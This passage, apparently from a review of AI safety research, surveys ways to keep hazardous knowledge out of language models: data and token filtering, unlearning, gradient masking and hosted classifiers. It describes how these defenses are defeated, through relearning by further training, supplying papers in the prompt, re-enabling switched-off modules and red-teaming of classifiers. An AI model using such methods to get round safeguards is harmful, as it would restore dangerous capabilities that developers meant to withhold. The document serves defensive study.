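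Filtering failed when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a layperson could answer using the right paper's abstract, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining the abstract with further training defeated every defense they tried. They point out that a person who can find the paper could also read it without a model. This is less reassuring for a strong model, which could combine many papers and explain the result.

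### Finer filters and active suppression

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, even when only a few lines are hazardous. Models can learn from such fragments, as GPT-2 did when it picked up some French from short quotations in English text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They either hid a token from the model or kept it as context without training the model to predict it. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, while preserving knowledge of the rest of biology.

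Hiding tokens left the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, only as good at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering documents left it only as good as one trained with about 1/30. Both methods had more effect on larger models. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

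Rathi and Radford's relearning test showed a smaller benefit from document filtering than *Deep Ignorance* reports. To bring the 1.8-billion-parameter model back to the ordinary level on medical text, an attacker needed only about 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, but 13 times as many after hiding tokens. The studies differ in subject, filter and attack, and Rathi and Radford measured how well a model predicts medical text, which may recover sooner than the ability to answer questions. Together, the studies support the conclusion that filtering resists relearning better than unlearning does, by a margin that depends heavily on how the filtering is done.

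Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model trained on filtered data can learn to refuse questions about the filtered topic. After training on example refusals, the model with hidden tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The model with document filtering had trouble distinguishing medical questions from others.

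The effect of filtering out a subject may last even longer if the model is also trained against it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated ordinary training on filtered text with gradient ascent on the unwanted subject, again medicine. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to reach the ordinary level as after filtering alone. Jang and colleagues had used the same gradient ascent objective on finished models. Its effect may last longer here because the model never had the knowledge.

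Filtering also works on models trained on other kinds of data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data made models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters perform worse on viral proteins but not on other proteins.

### What each approach asks of developers and users

Filtering takes little computation. Masking carried a penalty of about 5% on general subjects in the Wikipedia test and made the training program more complicated. The larger drawback is that a developer who discovers a new hazard after training, or finds that the filter missed something, has to train again or fall back on unlearning. Unlearning is much weaker, but it takes little computation and works on a model that already exists.

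All of these methods also depend on someone knowing which texts make a model dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that researchers do not yet fully understand how training data leads to particular abilities, and that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. But removing a broader field also removes more legitimate knowledge. Cloud and colleagues note that a model might learn enough from general biology alone to help with a weapon.

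Absorption reduces the dependence on complete labels, but someone still has to name the subject and label a good sample of it.

A filtered model lacks hazardous knowledge even when legitimate users need it. Masking yields the two versions that Li and colleagues suggested, a full one for approved users and one for the public with the knowledge deleted. In the Wikipedia experiment, though, the full version wasn't worth using, because it had learned biology so inefficiently that ordinary training would have reached the same level with 85% less computation. Looser masks cut this figure to 30%, but deletion then removed somewhat less biology than filtering did. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a filtered model and letting approved users connect it to a database of sensitive papers, since a filtered model can still use information supplied to it.

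### Served models and published ones

These schemes for approved users work only if the provider keeps the weights private. The provider can then also screen questions and answers, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Knowledge removal is then one of several safeguards an attacker has to get past.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. Anyone can retrain the model, remove the filters around it or connect it to a search engine. Safeguards therefore have to be in the weights, and the most useful are those that survive retraining longest. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accordingly calls filtering training data one of the most durable defenses for published models. It also recommends other safeguards, because filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it.

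A developer using modules would have to delete the sensitive ones before publishing the model. If they were only switched off, anyone with the file could switch them on again. Roland and colleagues found that this restores the removed ability in full.

### What developers report

Filtering is the method with the clearest evidence of use in practice. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier laboratories do some basic filtering for safety, and Shilov and colleagues describe the practice as spreading. Together they cite documents from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, including the reports on gpt-oss and Gemma 3, two families of models with published weights. But O'Brien and colleagues reviewed such statements in 2025 and found that no developer said precisely what it had filtered, how much, or how it had checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell how well these filters cover a given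 hazard.

It is unclear whether any developer has used unlearning on a released model. The same three papers treat unlearning as a research method and judge it too easy to reverse. Gradient masking seems to be further from use. Roland and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that putting GRAM into production would take significant effort and that frontier developers may prefer to avoid the complexity.

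Developers can also put separate classifiers around models they host. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company invited outsiders to break its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026, and compared their results with its own automated attacks. These classifiers block answers but leave the knowledge in the model, so they are of no use once the weights are public.

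### Removal without a full explanation

Another practical advantage of filtering and masking over locating knowledge in a finished model is that they don't require anyone to explain how the model works. Two of the laboratories best placed to produce such explanations have made them a lower priority. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted away from its long-term goal of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. The team now favors work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehavior they don't put into words. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

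Neither team has said that a full explanation is impossible, and removal methods need much less than one. But extending Guo and colleagues' search from athletes to laboratory procedures would require a far more detailed account of the network, and safety researchers probably shouldn't count on these two teams to provide it.

A partial explanation of one model can still help keep knowledge out of another. To identify the medical words in their training data, Rathi and Radford started with 600 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in one of Google's Gemma models. They used these features to label text for a small classifier, which then filtered the data for new models.
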